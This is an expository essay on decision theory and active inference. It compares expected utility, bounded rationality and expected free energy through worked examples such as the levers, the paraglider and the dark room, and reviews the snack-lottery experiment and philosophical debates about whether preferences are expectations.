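Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, reached a similar formula by asking how an agent should choose when thinking is costly. An antelope that compared every escape route before it ran would already have been eaten. Their agent begins with a default distribution p₀ over its options, which it would follow without any thought. Deliberation changes this into a new distribution p, which the agent chooses to maximise

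E[U] − (1/β) D(p ‖ p₀)

The first term is the expected utility of the choice, and the second is the cost of deliberating. Here β measures the agent's resources, so a large β makes deliberation cheap. The best distribution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) exp(βU(x))

When β is zero, the agent follows its default, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best option. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) presents the same problem as constrained optimisation. The agent maximises expected utility while keeping the divergence from its default below a fixed bound, which determines β.

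Ortega and Braun derive the form of the cost from three requirements on the cost of making an event certain. This cost must depend only on the event's probability, add up over successive steps, and be higher for less probable events. Only a positive multiple of the event's surprisal meets all three.

Finding the best trade-off between utility and thought is itself a hard problem that takes thought to solve. Ortega and Braun argue that the agent doesn't have to reason about its limits. It can sample options at random, keep the best so far and stop when its resources run out. Its choices would then roughly follow the formula above, with β corresponding to the number of samples. In one of their examples, the agent draws numbers from 1 to 10 and loses 0.02 for each draw. The expected gain from another draw keeps shrinking, and the best number of draws is about 35.

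In the lever example, suppose the animal's default is to press each lever half the time. It then presses the first lever with probability 0.55 when β is 1 and 0.88 when β is 10. For every positive β, it sometimes presses the worse lever but presses the better one more often. The divergence in this theory concerns the animal's choice between levers, unlike the divergence in active inference, which concerns what the levers deliver.

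Ortega and Braun's general theory covers both cases by giving each variable its own β. For an action, β measures how well the agent can optimise. For a chance event, β near zero means the agent accepts the probabilities as they are. Ordinary expected utility results when β is infinite for actions and zero for chance events. Divergence control treats every variable as an action. Outcomes then vary because the agent controls them imperfectly, and the surroundings may not be random.

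A gamble treated as an action looks far too attractive. Ortega and Braun value a set of options by its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed utility that would be exactly as good:

V = (1/β) ln Σ p₀(o) exp(βU(o))

With β at 1, the second lever has a value of ln(0.45e² + 0.55e⁻²) = 1.22, compared with an expected utility of −0.2. The animal would value the lever as if it could, with some effort, steer the result and get food 98 per cent of the time. This may be reasonable for a skilled movement, but it is a mistake for a lever whose result the animal can't influence.

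In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?* (2015), Ortega and Braun suggest that one can read intrinsic value as a penalty for processing information. If the default gives each of N outcomes the same probability, the divergence from it is ln N − H(Q), so an action with widely spread outcomes receives a small penalty. This reading is plausible for the antelope, because a precise escape takes more planning than a rough one. It fits the animal's choice of levers less well, because pressing the first lever takes no more thought than pressing the second.

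### Kuhn's bridge from expected utility

Kuhn uses bounded rationality to connect expected utility with active inference. The derivation starts with an agent that maximises expected utility, and limits how far its distribution over future states, Q(s|a), can depart from a baseline, P(s|a). The best distribution within that limit is

P*(s|a) = P(s|a) exp(βU(s)) / Z(a), where Z(a) = Σ P(s|a) exp(βU(s))

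Kuhn takes this as the agent's preference distribution, assumes that it is the same for every action, and substitutes it back into the objective. Apart from a constant, this leaves the divergence D(Q(s|a) ‖ P*(s)). This is the expected free energy of an agent that sees the state, and Kuhn concludes that the two agents behave identically in such problems.

Dropping the constant requires an extra condition. Kuhn treats ln Z as the same for every action, but Z(a) depends on the probabilities of that action's own outcomes. If each lever's real probabilities serve as its baseline and β is 1, ln Z is 0 for the first lever and 1.22 for the second. These are the levers' certainty equivalents, which a bounded agent would use to rank them. The derivation works if every action has the same baseline, such as one that gives all states equal probability. Z is then constant, and the bounded agent and the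 active inference agent make the same choices.

Kuhn finds that the objectives differ when the agent can't see the state. The objective from bounded rationality is then the divergence of predicted from preferred states and observations taken together. In Kuhn's form, this equals expected free energy minus ambiguity, which leaves only the risk. The bounded agent would score the second lever 1.655 under all three models of the lever's randomness, so it would no longer matter how the model separates states from noise. But with λ at 1, the agent would always take the gamble.

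### The paraglider

Kuhn also gives an example in which expected utility seems to do better. A paraglider must choose which of two mountains to climb, with a chasm between them. The first is 1 kilometre high, and the climb succeeds with probability 0.6. The second is 1.5 kilometres high, and the climb succeeds with probability 0.4. A failed climb ends in the chasm, at a height of zero.

Kuhn makes the preferred probability of each place proportional to the exponential of its height. Both climbs have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and an entropy of 0.673 nats, so both have an expected free energy of −1.273, excluding ln Z. The active inference agent is therefore indifferent between them, but a cautious person would not be. Economists represent caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra kilometre adds less than the one before. If utility is the square root of height,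 the first mountain has an expected utility of 0.6 and the second 0.4 × √1.5 = 0.49, so the paraglider takes the safer route.

But this comparison gives the two agents different preferences. If the exponent also uses the square root of height, the active inference agent chooses the first mountain too. The entropies are equal and cancel, leaving a difference of 0.11λ. Kuhn recognises this possibility, but doubts that active inference can allow each agent its own utility function, because its proponents try to ground behaviour in physics rather than subjective values. In practice, proponents already give each simulated agent its own preferences, and the formula does not tie the log preferred probability of a place to its height in kilometres. The example therefore counts against one choice of preferences, but not against the objective.

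The example is more revealing with a third option, a gentle hill 0.7 kilometres high that the paraglider is certain to reach. Its expected height is greater than that of either mountain, so even a risk-neutral person would choose it. With height in the exponent and λ at 1, the hill scores −0.7 and each mountain scores −1.273. The active inference agent prefers the lower score, so it accepts a 40 or 60 per cent chance of falling into the chasm. It chooses the hill only if λ is above 6.7, or above 2.8 if the exponent uses the square root of height. A concave utility function can outweigh the entropy term in a particular choice, but the term remains part of the objective.

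Da Costa and colleagues associate minimising the divergence with risk-averse decisions. But the entropy term promotes risk-seeking in the economist's sense, because it always favours a lottery over a certain outcome with the same expected utility.

### An experiment with snacks

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues tested whether people seek both utility and entropy over outcomes. Twenty students at the University of Salzburg agreed not to eat for at least three and a half hours before the experiment. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the experimenters used the six ranked in the middle to avoid strong likes and dislikes.

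The students then made 300 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely to be the prize, so its entropy was the logarithm of the number of snacks. At the end, the experimenters picked one of each student's choices at random and gave the student a snack from the chosen lottery. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

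The first analysis predicted each student's choices from how the lotteries differed in expected utility, variance of utility and entropy. The coefficient for entropy was positive for 16 of the 20 students, significantly so for 14, and significantly negative for three. A model comparison that allowed for differences between people gave a 99 per cent probability that the model with entropy was more common in the population than the model without it. The probability was 92 per cent when the comparison used only trials with similar expected utilities.

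The average student therefore behaved like an agent that minimises divergence. The three students who avoided entropy are harder to explain, because such an agent never counts entropy against an option. Differences in λ would change how much entropy matters relative to utility, but not the direction of its effect.

In a second analysis, Schwartenbeck and colleagues compared an active inference model with a version that left out the entropy term. They estimated the students' preferences from their choices. For precision (γ), which sets how consistently someone chooses the better option, they either estimated a separate value for each student or gave everyone the same value. The table shows total scores on the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for free parameters. In the form used here, scores closer to zero are better.

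| | With entropy | Without entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Precision estimated for each student | −4,680 | −4,957 |
| Same precision for everyone | −5,171 | −5,167 |

When each student had their own precision, the model with entropy did better by 276 points and fitted 15 of the 20 students better, two of them by less than a point. One student accounted for 182 of the 276 points. The researchers' formal comparison, which is less sensitive to such outliers than a simple total, also favoured the entropy model. When all the students had the same precision, the two models did about equally well. Precision multiplies the whole score, so sharing it across students makes one nat of entropy influence everyone's choices equally, and the students evidently differed in how much it influenced them.

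In trials where the fitted active inference model strongly favoured one lottery and the fitted utility model did not, the students chose that lottery 75 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had fitted both models to the same choices.

In a control experiment, another 19 students chose between sets of one to four colours instead of snacks. After each choice, a square in one of the colours from the chosen set appeared on the screen for four seconds. The students again tended to choose the larger set. Schwartenbeck and colleagues consider this result outside the scope of classical economics because the colours had no explicit utility. But the students did prefer some colours to others, and the preferences the researchers inferred from their choices correlated highly with the students' ratings of the colours.

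Neither experiment separates entropy from the number of different items. Someone who liked seeing more snacks or colours would have made the same choices, and Schwartenbeck and colleagues mention a perceptual preference for more items on the screen. A sharper test would keep the items the same and vary their probabilities. Four equally likely snacks have an entropy of 1.386 nats, but if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.168 nats.

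People may also enjoy variety or suspense. An economist could include that enjoyment in the utility of an outcome, and Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model can accommodate a taste for entropy. They argue that active inference requires such a taste, while expected utility theory would have to add it. Active inference suggests two other explanations for choosing a larger lottery, keeping options open and satisfying curiosity, but both fit the snack task poorly. The students couldn't pick from the lottery later, and they didn't learn during the task which snack each lottery had produced.

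There does not seem to be a published replication. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* (2021) cites the experiment as evidence that surprise minimisation, which it calls an extension of utility maximisation, explains choices better. Some later work on learning points the other way. In *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Sumiya and Katahira (2020) propose a model in which a surprising outcome is worth less to the person who receives it, so people come to avoid options that often surprise them. Surprise in their model is the size of the gap between predicted and actual reward, not surprisal under a preference distribution. People in their model also learn about the options by trial and error, while the students in Salzburg could see every possible prize before they chose.

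## The objection that expecting is not wanting

An agent can score its plans with a preference distribution without believing that the preferred observations will happen. Many proponents of active inference make a stronger claim, that an agent's preferences are themselves expectations. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, see "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Critics answer that people often expect what they don't want, and that one probability can't represent both expecting and wanting.

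Much of this debate concerns predictive processing, a family of theories that includes active inference. In these theories, the brain constantly works to reduce prediction error, the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses.

### Two directions of fit

Beliefs and desires differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If an animal believes its burrow is warm and then feels cold, it should revise the belief. If it wants the burrow to be warm, it should plug the draught and keep the desire. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. According to the Humean theory of motivation, action requires a desire as well as a belief. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) add the philosopher David Lewis's point that any values can go with any beliefs. Two farmers may agree on the chance of rain while one hopes for it and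 the other dreads it.

Gershman's example of someone born into poverty shows that what a person expects can differ greatly from what they want. Suppose this person goes hungry on 70 per cent of days, and knows it. Under their expectations, going hungry has a surprisal of 0.357 nats and having enough to eat has a surprisal of 1.204. If surprisal measured how bad an outcome was, having enough to eat would be worse than going hungry. Under a preference distribution that gives having enough to eat a probability of 0.95, going hungry has a surprisal of 2.996 nats. The person needs the probability of 0.7 to decide how much food to save, while the preference explains why they save at all. If an inborn expectation of plenty replaced the probability of 0.7, they would save too little.

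In Bayesian statistics, a belief is a probability distribution. Junker and colleagues accept this usage, and point out that the distribution's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it. Under the objection, a designer can therefore write desires as probabilities, but cannot also use those probabilities as the agent's forecast.

### A preference used as a belief

A medical example shows what goes wrong when one distribution has both uses. Suppose someone feels unwell and thinks that fever and health are equally likely. A thermometer gives a high reading with probability 0.9 if they have a fever and 0.2 if they are healthy. After a high reading, Bayes' rule gives

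P(fever | high) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

The person would much rather be healthy, so their preference distribution gives health a probability of 0.95. If they used this as their prior belief, the same reading would give

P(fever | high) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.19

They would need three independent high readings to be as sure of the fever as they were after one in the first calculation. A stronger preference makes the error worse. With a preferred probability of 0.9999 for health, they would need seven high readings before they thought a fever more likely than not.

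This wishful thinking also makes the person less likely to get what they want. Suppose a medicine cures a fever nine times in ten, but its bitter taste adds 1 nat to the expected surprisal. Under the preference distribution, a fever has 2.944 nats more surprisal than health. If the person assigns a probability of 0.82 to having a fever, taking the medicine lowers the expected surprisal of their state of health by 0.9 × 0.82 × 2.944 = 2.17 nats, which is more than the taste adds, so they take it. If wishful thinking lowers that probability to 0.19, the reduction is only 0.51 nats, so they don't take it.

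### The dark room

If the brain only minimises prediction error, it is hard to see why anyone would leave a dark, quiet room where nothing surprising happens. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), the philosopher Colin Klein traces an early form of this idea to David Mumford, who in 1992 compared perfect prediction to nirvana. Mumford was describing the cortex's goal, not raising an objection. Hunger does not obviously give someone a reason to leave the room. *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), by the psychologists Sun and Firestone, repeats Klein's point that a person lying in the dark could accurately predict getting hungrier and then dying.

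Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discussed the problem in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, which is written as a dialogue. Friston replied that surprisal depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. Creatures like us do not expect to live in dark rooms, so we would find one surprising and leave.

Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 0.02 and each of four ordinary sights a probability of 0.245. In a dark room its sensations never vary, so their entropy is zero, but each moment of darkness has a surprisal of 3.912 nats. Outside, it sees the four sights equally often, so the entropy rises to 1.386 nats but the average surprisal falls to 1.406 nats. An animal that minimised surprisal under its model would therefore leave the room, even though staying would minimise the entropy of its sensations.

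The animal leaves only if its time in the room doesn't change its expectations too much. Suppose those expectations have the weight of 50 earlier moments, one dark and the rest split equally among the four sights, and the animal updates them by counting. If the door stays locked for 12 moments, the counts out of 62 will be 13 for darkness and 12.25 for each sight. Darkness is now less surprising than any of the sights, so the animal stays when the door opens. To be sure of leaving, it needs an expectation of light that no amount of darkness can revise. Such an expectation behaves like a desire, because a belief should change with the evidence.

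In Friston and colleagues' dialogue, Thornton, the information theorist, raised another difficulty. He described several robots filming a football match, each with its own way of assigning probabilities to what its camera sees. When a pink blob appears, one robot finds it unsurprising and does nothing, while another recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Both minimise surprisal, so the principle does not determine which behaviour to expect. Friston answered that evolution would select the model with the lowest average free energy in a given environment. Clark, the philosopher, doubted that this would favour a single model, because many different animals live successfully in the same wood. Friston also acknowledged a deliberate tautology, that agents suited to dark rooms can exist only if something can survive in dark rooms, as some cave animals do.

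Sun and Firestone argue that this flexibility creates a dilemma. The claim that we leave dark rooms because we predict that we won't linger in them is either false, if we make no such prediction, or trivially true, if we can credit people with whatever prediction fits their behaviour. We could equally say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that such "self-reinforcement" explained nothing, because it could be used to account for any behaviour.

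A utility invented to fit a choice explains it no better than an expectation invented to fit it. Researchers need to measure expectations or utilities separately from the behaviour they want to explain. But independent measurements of expectation would count against equating it with preference. A rat that has learned to expect shocks in a box may freeze before any shock comes. The freezing is good evidence that it expects a shock, yet the rat will avoid the box if it can. Someone who equates expectation with preference could reply that the rat has a deeper expectation of being unhurt, but they would then have to explain why this expectation guides its choices when the accurate one does not.

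Van de Cruys and colleagues give such an explanation in terms of optimism. On their account, agents are biased toward predicting good outcomes, such as adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and act to make those predictions come true. In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone object that what counts as optimistic depends on what the agent wants. An ascetic who hopes for a day of solitary meditation would not be cheered by the prospect of a feast. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends the free energy approach but also rejects this use of "optimism", pointing out that an agent whose characteristic state was sitting in the dark would count as equally optimistic for expecting to do so.

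Another answer appeals to curiosity. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue that agents who minimise prediction error over the long term will explore, and so will leave the room. This is plausible for a young animal with much to learn. But Sun and Firestone mention people who replay a favourite song, from which they learn almost nothing, and terminally ill people who take a long-awaited trip, with little time left to use what they learn.

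A 2026 review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has restated the dark-room objection, and repeats the answer that surprise is relative to a model. That answer shows that surprisal minimisers need not seek out dark rooms, but it leaves open whether the expectations that lead them to leave are really beliefs.

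### Planning models keep two distributions

Active inference agents that plan avoid the thermometer error because their preferences are separate from their generative model. In the usual programs, as Junker and colleagues describe them, learning changes the model's probabilities but not the preferences. Similarly, the navigation agents tested in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) learn how their actions move them around a grid, while the researchers set a separate distribution that specifies where they should try to go.

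Junker and colleagues illustrate the separation with an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It explores, learns correctly that it will see blue everywhere, and still prefers red. This kind of model can easily represent the person born into poverty, who is in the same position.

Instrumental value can favour food over shocks only if it uses two distributions, one for what the agent prefers and a separate one for what it predicts under a plan. Gershman writes the rule that utility equals log probability with a probability that is conditional on the plan, p(o|π). If we took this literally as the agent's prediction for that plan, the plan's expected surprisal would be the entropy of the predicted observations. A lever that always gave food and a lever that always gave a shock would both score zero, and so would sitting in a dark room. The risk would also be zero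 for every plan, because a distribution has no divergence from itself.

Separate distributions also handle what Sun and Firestone call the pessimistic prediction problem. Someone going out for the evening may predict that they will drink too much, and so take less cash. If predictions were self-fulfilling, expecting to drink too much should make them drink more, and expecting a stock-market crash should make people try to cause one.

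A planner can predict a bad outcome and act to prevent it. Suppose a person expects to drink too much with probability 0.7 if they take a full wallet and 0.3 if they take little cash, and their preferred probability of drinking too much is 0.05. The expected surprisal is 2.112 nats with the full wallet and 0.935 nats with little cash, so they take little cash. If they used their 0.7 forecast as the preference, drinking too much would have the lower surprisal and they would take the full wallet.

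This solves the problem by giving up the claim that desires are nothing more than expectations. Junker and colleagues argue that the preference distribution has the two main features of a desire: the agent uses it as a standard for choosing between plans, and it does not change whenever the agent's beliefs about its surroundings change. Calling it a prior belief doesn't alter what it does in the model. Some researchers have built agents that learn preferences from observed outcomes, using the same Bayesian rule they use to learn about the world. Junker and colleagues think this could bring the original problem back, because an agent that learned its preferences and beliefs from the same evidence would come to like whatever it expected.

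### Motor control uses one prediction

In active inference accounts of movement, a single prediction serves as both belief and goal. To reach for a mug, the brain predicts what the muscles and joints would signal if the hand were already there. The hand is still by the person's side, so the prediction is wrong. Reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the signals match the prediction. Bradshaw, Press and Davis (2026), in *Active inference and speech motor control*, explain that such predictions replace motor commands. They contrast this with a standard model of speech called state feedback control, which compares an estimate of where the tongue and lips are with a separate representation of where they should be.

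The hand can move only if the brain doesn't correct its false prediction too soon. The brain therefore gives the prediction a high precision, meaning a large weight, and discounts evidence that the hand has not yet moved. Suppose the mug is 30 centimetres from the hand, and the brain estimates the hand's position by taking a weighted average of the predicted and sensed positions. If the sensed position has four times the weight of the predicted one, the estimate is 6 centimetres from where the hand started, so the person mostly perceives where the hand is and gives up the prediction. If the weights are reversed, the estimate is 24 centimetres. The brain then keeps the prediction long enough to drive the movement, but the person is badly wrong about where their hand is.

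Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that precision is zero-sum, because more weight for the prediction means less for the evidence. A prediction that works as a desire can't also respond to evidence as a belief should. Yet people can monitor a reaching movement while making it, and adjust when something unexpectedly disturbs it. In the example, if a bump pushed the hand back from 15 to 10 centimetres, the estimated position would change only from 27 to 26. The reflex could still correct the movement, because it responds to the full gap between predicted and sensed signals. But the model would not explain how the person noticed the size of the bump. In a note to *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein raises a related worry, crediting a suggestion by Wolfgang Schwartz. If what we perceive is the brain's best prediction, we would have to hallucinate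 reaching the goal to move towards it, which Klein calls absurd.

A proponent could say that only signals from the muscles and joints are discounted, while vision and hearing show what is happening. Bradshaw and colleagues describe a speaker who tries to say "head" but hears "had". The auditory error changes the predictions sent to the muscles, and these change the vowel. This explains how hearing can correct a movement, but the speaker must register both the vowel they heard and the one they intended to notice the error.

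Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and they find the account of how the spinal cord carries out movements elegant. But they object to removing the distinction at every level. The motor reply therefore supports reducing desire to expectation only for part of the nervous system, and even there the expectation must persist despite the evidence against it.

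### How much of the reduction survives

In *Beyond desire?* (2020), Clark argues that desires emerge from webs of prior "beliefs", some of which bring about actions. On this view, precision determines whether a prediction acts as a belief or a goal. Van de Cruys and colleagues describe the direction of fit as "a constant negotiation". In their example, a child who aims to be good at maths discovers that she is not very good and revises her expectation, so her goal becomes more like a belief. This may describe some children, but another might respond by wanting even more to be good at maths. Her estimate of her ability would fall while her desire grew, so she would need at least two representations.

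Klein questions how such a system could learn. A prediction like "I drink water when I'm thirsty" must resist revision to make a thirsty person drink, but someone who learns that the water is contaminated has to stop at once. One could add exceptions for contaminated water, fasts and hunger strikes, but Sun and Firestone note that with enough exceptions, the prediction merely describes what people do. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that a hunger striker's social and ideological expectations temporarily receive more precision than their expectations about food. Junker and colleagues reply that something has to adjust the precision appropriately, and that explaining this by the person's own will would reintroduce desire. A planner with separate preferences can adapt more easily, by changing its prediction of what drinking the contaminated water will lead to while keeping its preference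 for being healthy.

Proponents could respond that a theory of the brain only has to produce the right behaviour. In a 2020 letter about the dark room, Klein argues that it also has to explain how motivation works within limits of space, speed and energy. A long list of conditional predictions might reproduce a person's choices and still be a poor account of how they make them.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, address the worry that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire. They reply that its models of decision-making nevertheless contain both beliefs and desires in the everyday sense, and they separate these models from models of motor control, where the everyday distinction need not apply. In a planning model, the preference distribution would represent what someone desires and how strongly. With this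 reply they defend active inference against the objection, but they also concede the critics' main point, that an adequate model of choice needs something that works as a desire.

Some researchers still prefer to describe desire as a kind of prediction. *Born to act* (2025) equates desire with the prediction of preferred states, starting from the states typical of the organism. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, begin with "first priors", predictions that have priority over others. These accounts may explain where desires come from, but they distinguish these predictions from others by their role in guiding action. A critic can therefore call them desires without losing any of the explanation.

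Even in planning models, expecting and intending coincide in one place. The probabilities that the agent gives to its plans are both a forecast of what it will do and the basis on which it chooses. Some models multiply them by a prior for habits, E(π), so that

Q(π) ∝ E(π) exp(−γG(π))

Suppose the person on a night out can stop drinking or carry on, and the exponential is three times as large for stopping. With equal priors, they stop with probability 0.75. If their past behaviour raises the prior for carrying on to 0.9, the probability of stopping falls to 0.25. This is a reasonable model of a habit, but not of someone who takes the forecast as a warning. A model of that person would need an agent that treats its later drinking as an event to predict and prevent, as it does when it leaves the cash at home.

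## Whether the objective follows from the free energy principle

Researchers in reinforcement learning often add an exploration bonus to their objective. Proponents of active inference say they need no such bonus, because expected free energy follows from the free energy principle and already contains information gain. If so, expected utility is incomplete, because an agent that persists must also value information.

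Parr and Friston (2018), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, give the usual argument, a reductio ad absurdum. An active inference agent infers its own actions, so it needs prior beliefs about which plans it will follow, and it acts to fulfil those beliefs. If it believed it would follow plans with high free energy, it would follow them and no longer minimise free energy. The only tenable belief is therefore that it will choose plans that minimise free energy in the future.

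But variational free energy applies to an observation the agent already has. The argument requires a definition of free energy for future observations, and there is more than one.

### Carrying free energy into the future

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, looked for the most direct extension. They required it to keep two properties of variational free energy. It should compare the agent's posterior beliefs with its model, and it should never be less than the surprisal it stands in for. The ordinary formula keeps both properties if the agent averages it over the observations it predicts. They call the result the free energy of the future:

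F_future = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

G = E[ln Q(s) − ln P̃(o, s)]

The second line is expected free energy. Both averages are over the predicted states and observations, and P̃(o, s) is a joint preference, a distribution over observations and states together. The formulas differ only in their first term. The free energy of the future contains the belief that the agent would hold after the observation, and expected free energy contains the belief it holds before. Subtracting one from the other gives

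F_future − G = E[ln Q(s|o) − ln Q(s)] = information gain

Expected free energy is therefore the direct extension minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is included by definition, and that minimising free energy into the future doesn't imply that an agent will explore.

The result of the direct extension depends on the joint preference. One option is P̃(o)Q(s|o), which adds preferences over observations but does not change how the agent infers states from observations. If those inferences are exact, the terms for states cancel and the free energy of the future equals the expected surprisal. The most direct extension of the free energy principle then has the agent maximise expected utility, as in the theory that active inference was supposed to go beyond.

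The joint preference can also combine a biased likelihood with the predicted states, as P̃(o|s)Q(s). In the simplest case, the agent prefers the same observations in every state, and this becomes P̃(o)Q(s). The free energy of the future is then the expected surprisal plus the information gain, so an agent that minimizes it avoids learning. Variational free energy similarly penalizes moving beliefs away from the prior, which stops an agent from changing its beliefs too much after one observation.

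Suppose the animal can choose between its old burrow, which may have a draught, and another burrow whose condition it knows. Both are warm nine evenings in ten, but the animal would learn something only by choosing the old burrow. Lower scores are better.

| Objective | Joint preference | Old burrow (nats) | Familiar burrow (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | P̃(o)Q(s\|o) | 0.346 | 0.346 |
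| Free energy of the future | P̃(o)Q(s) | 0.390 | 0.346 |
| Expected free energy | P̃(o)Q(s\|o) | 0.302 | 0.346 |
| Expected free energy | P̃(o)Q(s) | 0.346 | 0.346 |

Only one of the four combinations makes the animal curious.

Like variational free energy, the free energy of the future is an upper bound, so an agent that lowers it limits how high its expected surprisal can be. With exact inference, expected free energy equals expected surprisal minus the expected information gain, which is never negative. It is therefore a lower bound, and lowering it doesn't force expected surprisal down. If inference is inexact, an error term raises expected free energy, which becomes an upper bound when the error exceeds the information gain. This should be rare, because inference reduces the error while the agent seeks out information.

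Millidge and colleagues also tried to derive expected free energy from the expected surprisal by using the agent's prior belief about the state where the standard proof uses its posterior. This gives the right expression, but averaged as if observations and states were independent. Correcting the average requires assuming either that they are independent or that the posterior equals the prior. Either assumption makes the information gain, the term the proof was meant to explain, zero. Millidge and colleagues find the second assumption in a proof from Parr's 2019 doctoral thesis.

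A proponent can answer that the gap closes in the long run, since an agent that seeks information eventually runs out of things to learn. Millidge and colleagues accept this as a practical argument, but note that it is also the standard argument for exploration bonuses. They don't object to using expected free energy. Their analysis covers discrete time steps that the agent treats separately, and they leave open whether a derivation exists in continuous time, where the free energy principle was first formulated.

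Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) had already reached a compatible conclusion in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*. They separated the objective in the 2015 version of active inference from its methods for inference and for choosing actions, and found that the same methods can be used with other objectives, such as empowerment. The methods therefore don't require the objective to be expected free energy.

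### The free energy of the expected future

Millidge and colleagues propose an objective of their own. An agent should act so that what it predicts matches what it wants, and they measure the mismatch with a divergence:

F_expected = D(Q(o, s) ‖ P̃(o, s))

They call this the free energy of the expected future. Q is the agent's honest forecast and P̃ is a copy of its model biased towards what it prefers. Keeping the two apart avoids the thermometer error, in which a preference for health distorts a diagnosis. With the joint preference P̃(o)Q(s|o), the divergence splits into

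F_expected = Σ Q(s) D(Q(o|s) ‖ P̃(o)) − information gain

Because the last term is the same as in expected free energy, they expect an agent that uses this objective to explore in the same way. But the first term is the expected surprisal minus the ambiguity, so it draws the agent towards noisy observations, as they acknowledge. Ambiguity and information gain add up to the entropy of the predicted observations. If inference is exact, the whole objective is therefore

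F_expected = D(Q(o) ‖ P̃(o))

which is the risk. Two plans that lead to the same observations with the same probabilities get the same score, however much more one of them reveals. The old burrow and the familiar burrow both score 0.021 nats, so the animal has no reason to prefer the one where it can learn.

This objective has a better claim to follow from the free energy principle in one respect. Once the agent has made an observation, there is nothing left to average over, and the formula becomes variational free energy, provided that the agent has no preferences about the present. One objective could then cover both perception and planning, which expected free energy can't do. Millidge and colleagues suggest that one could argue from this that the principle requires it. However, the free energy of the future also becomes variational free energy when the observation is known, so this property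 rules out expected free energy but doesn't decide between the other two objectives, which can rank plans differently. For example, the free energy of the future ranks a burrow that is always warm above the sealed one, which is warm exactly as often as the animal prefers, while the free energy of the expected future reverses that order.

### Future observations as hidden states

Parr and Friston had earlier proposed generalised free energy, a single objective for past and future. They treat a future observation as a hidden state, which the agent has beliefs about until it occurs. Preferences become part of the generative model, whereas in the usual scheme they enter only through the prior over plans. These preferences make the agent's beliefs about the future more optimistic. The objective penalises this distortion, so it favours plans that lead to preferred outcomes without the distortion.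 Parr and Friston found that the agent's beliefs about its plans have the same form under both schemes, and say that expected free energy comes "for free".

In the notation of Millidge and colleagues, generalised free energy is

F_general = E[ln Q(o) + ln Q(s) − ln P̃(o, s)]

with P̃(o, s) proportional to P(o|s)P(s)P̃(o). If the agent's beliefs about future states match what the plan would bring, this is the risk plus the ambiguity, which is expected free energy. (It leaves out the factor that would make P̃(o, s) sum to one, although that factor varies from plan to plan.)

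The information gain enters through the first two terms. The logarithms treat the agent's beliefs about observations and states as independent, but the average uses a joint distribution in which they are related. This combination gives 0.302 nats for the old burrow. Using the joint distribution in both places would give the expected surprisal, 0.346 nats, and assuming independence in both would give 0.386 nats, which is worse. Assuming independence is a common way to save computation, but here it determines whether the agent values information, so it needs its own justification.

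### Which preferences are consistent

Expected free energy has several standard forms, and a derivation of one supports the others only if they are connected. Champion and colleagues examined four:

- risk over observations plus ambiguity
- expected surprisal minus information gain
- risk over states plus ambiguity
- the average surprisal of states and observations under the joint preference, minus the entropy of the predicted states

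They found that starting from risk over observations recovers all four forms, though the last two are then only upper limits on the first two. But they know of no derivation of this starting point from first principles. The appendix of the textbook on active inference by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston does derive risk over states, by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states, but starting there recovers only the last two forms. The derivation therefore doesn't yield the form that contains instrumental value and information gain.

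Connecting the forms also limits an agent's preferences over observations to those that some preference over states would produce. This excludes, for example, the animal's preference for being warm 99 per cent of the time.

Suppose an animal can tell by smell whether a predator is nearby, and is right 90 per cent of the time. If its preferences assign probability p to being safe, they assign probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) to smelling nothing, which always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The two observations can therefore differ in surprisal by at most ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. Since surprisal differences are λ times utility differences, this limits how strongly the animal can prefer one observation to the other.

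Because of the cap, an animal that minimised expected free energy would approach a predator to learn which of six equally likely trees is hollow, even if it had no use for a hollow tree. Moving from a safe place to one with a predator raises the probability of smelling the predator from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds at most 0.8 × 2.197 = 1.758 nats of expected surprisal. Learning which tree is hollow lowers expected free energy by more, ln 6 = 1.792 nats. The usual remedy is to raise λ, but that would push a preferred probability above 0.9 and break the connection between the forms.

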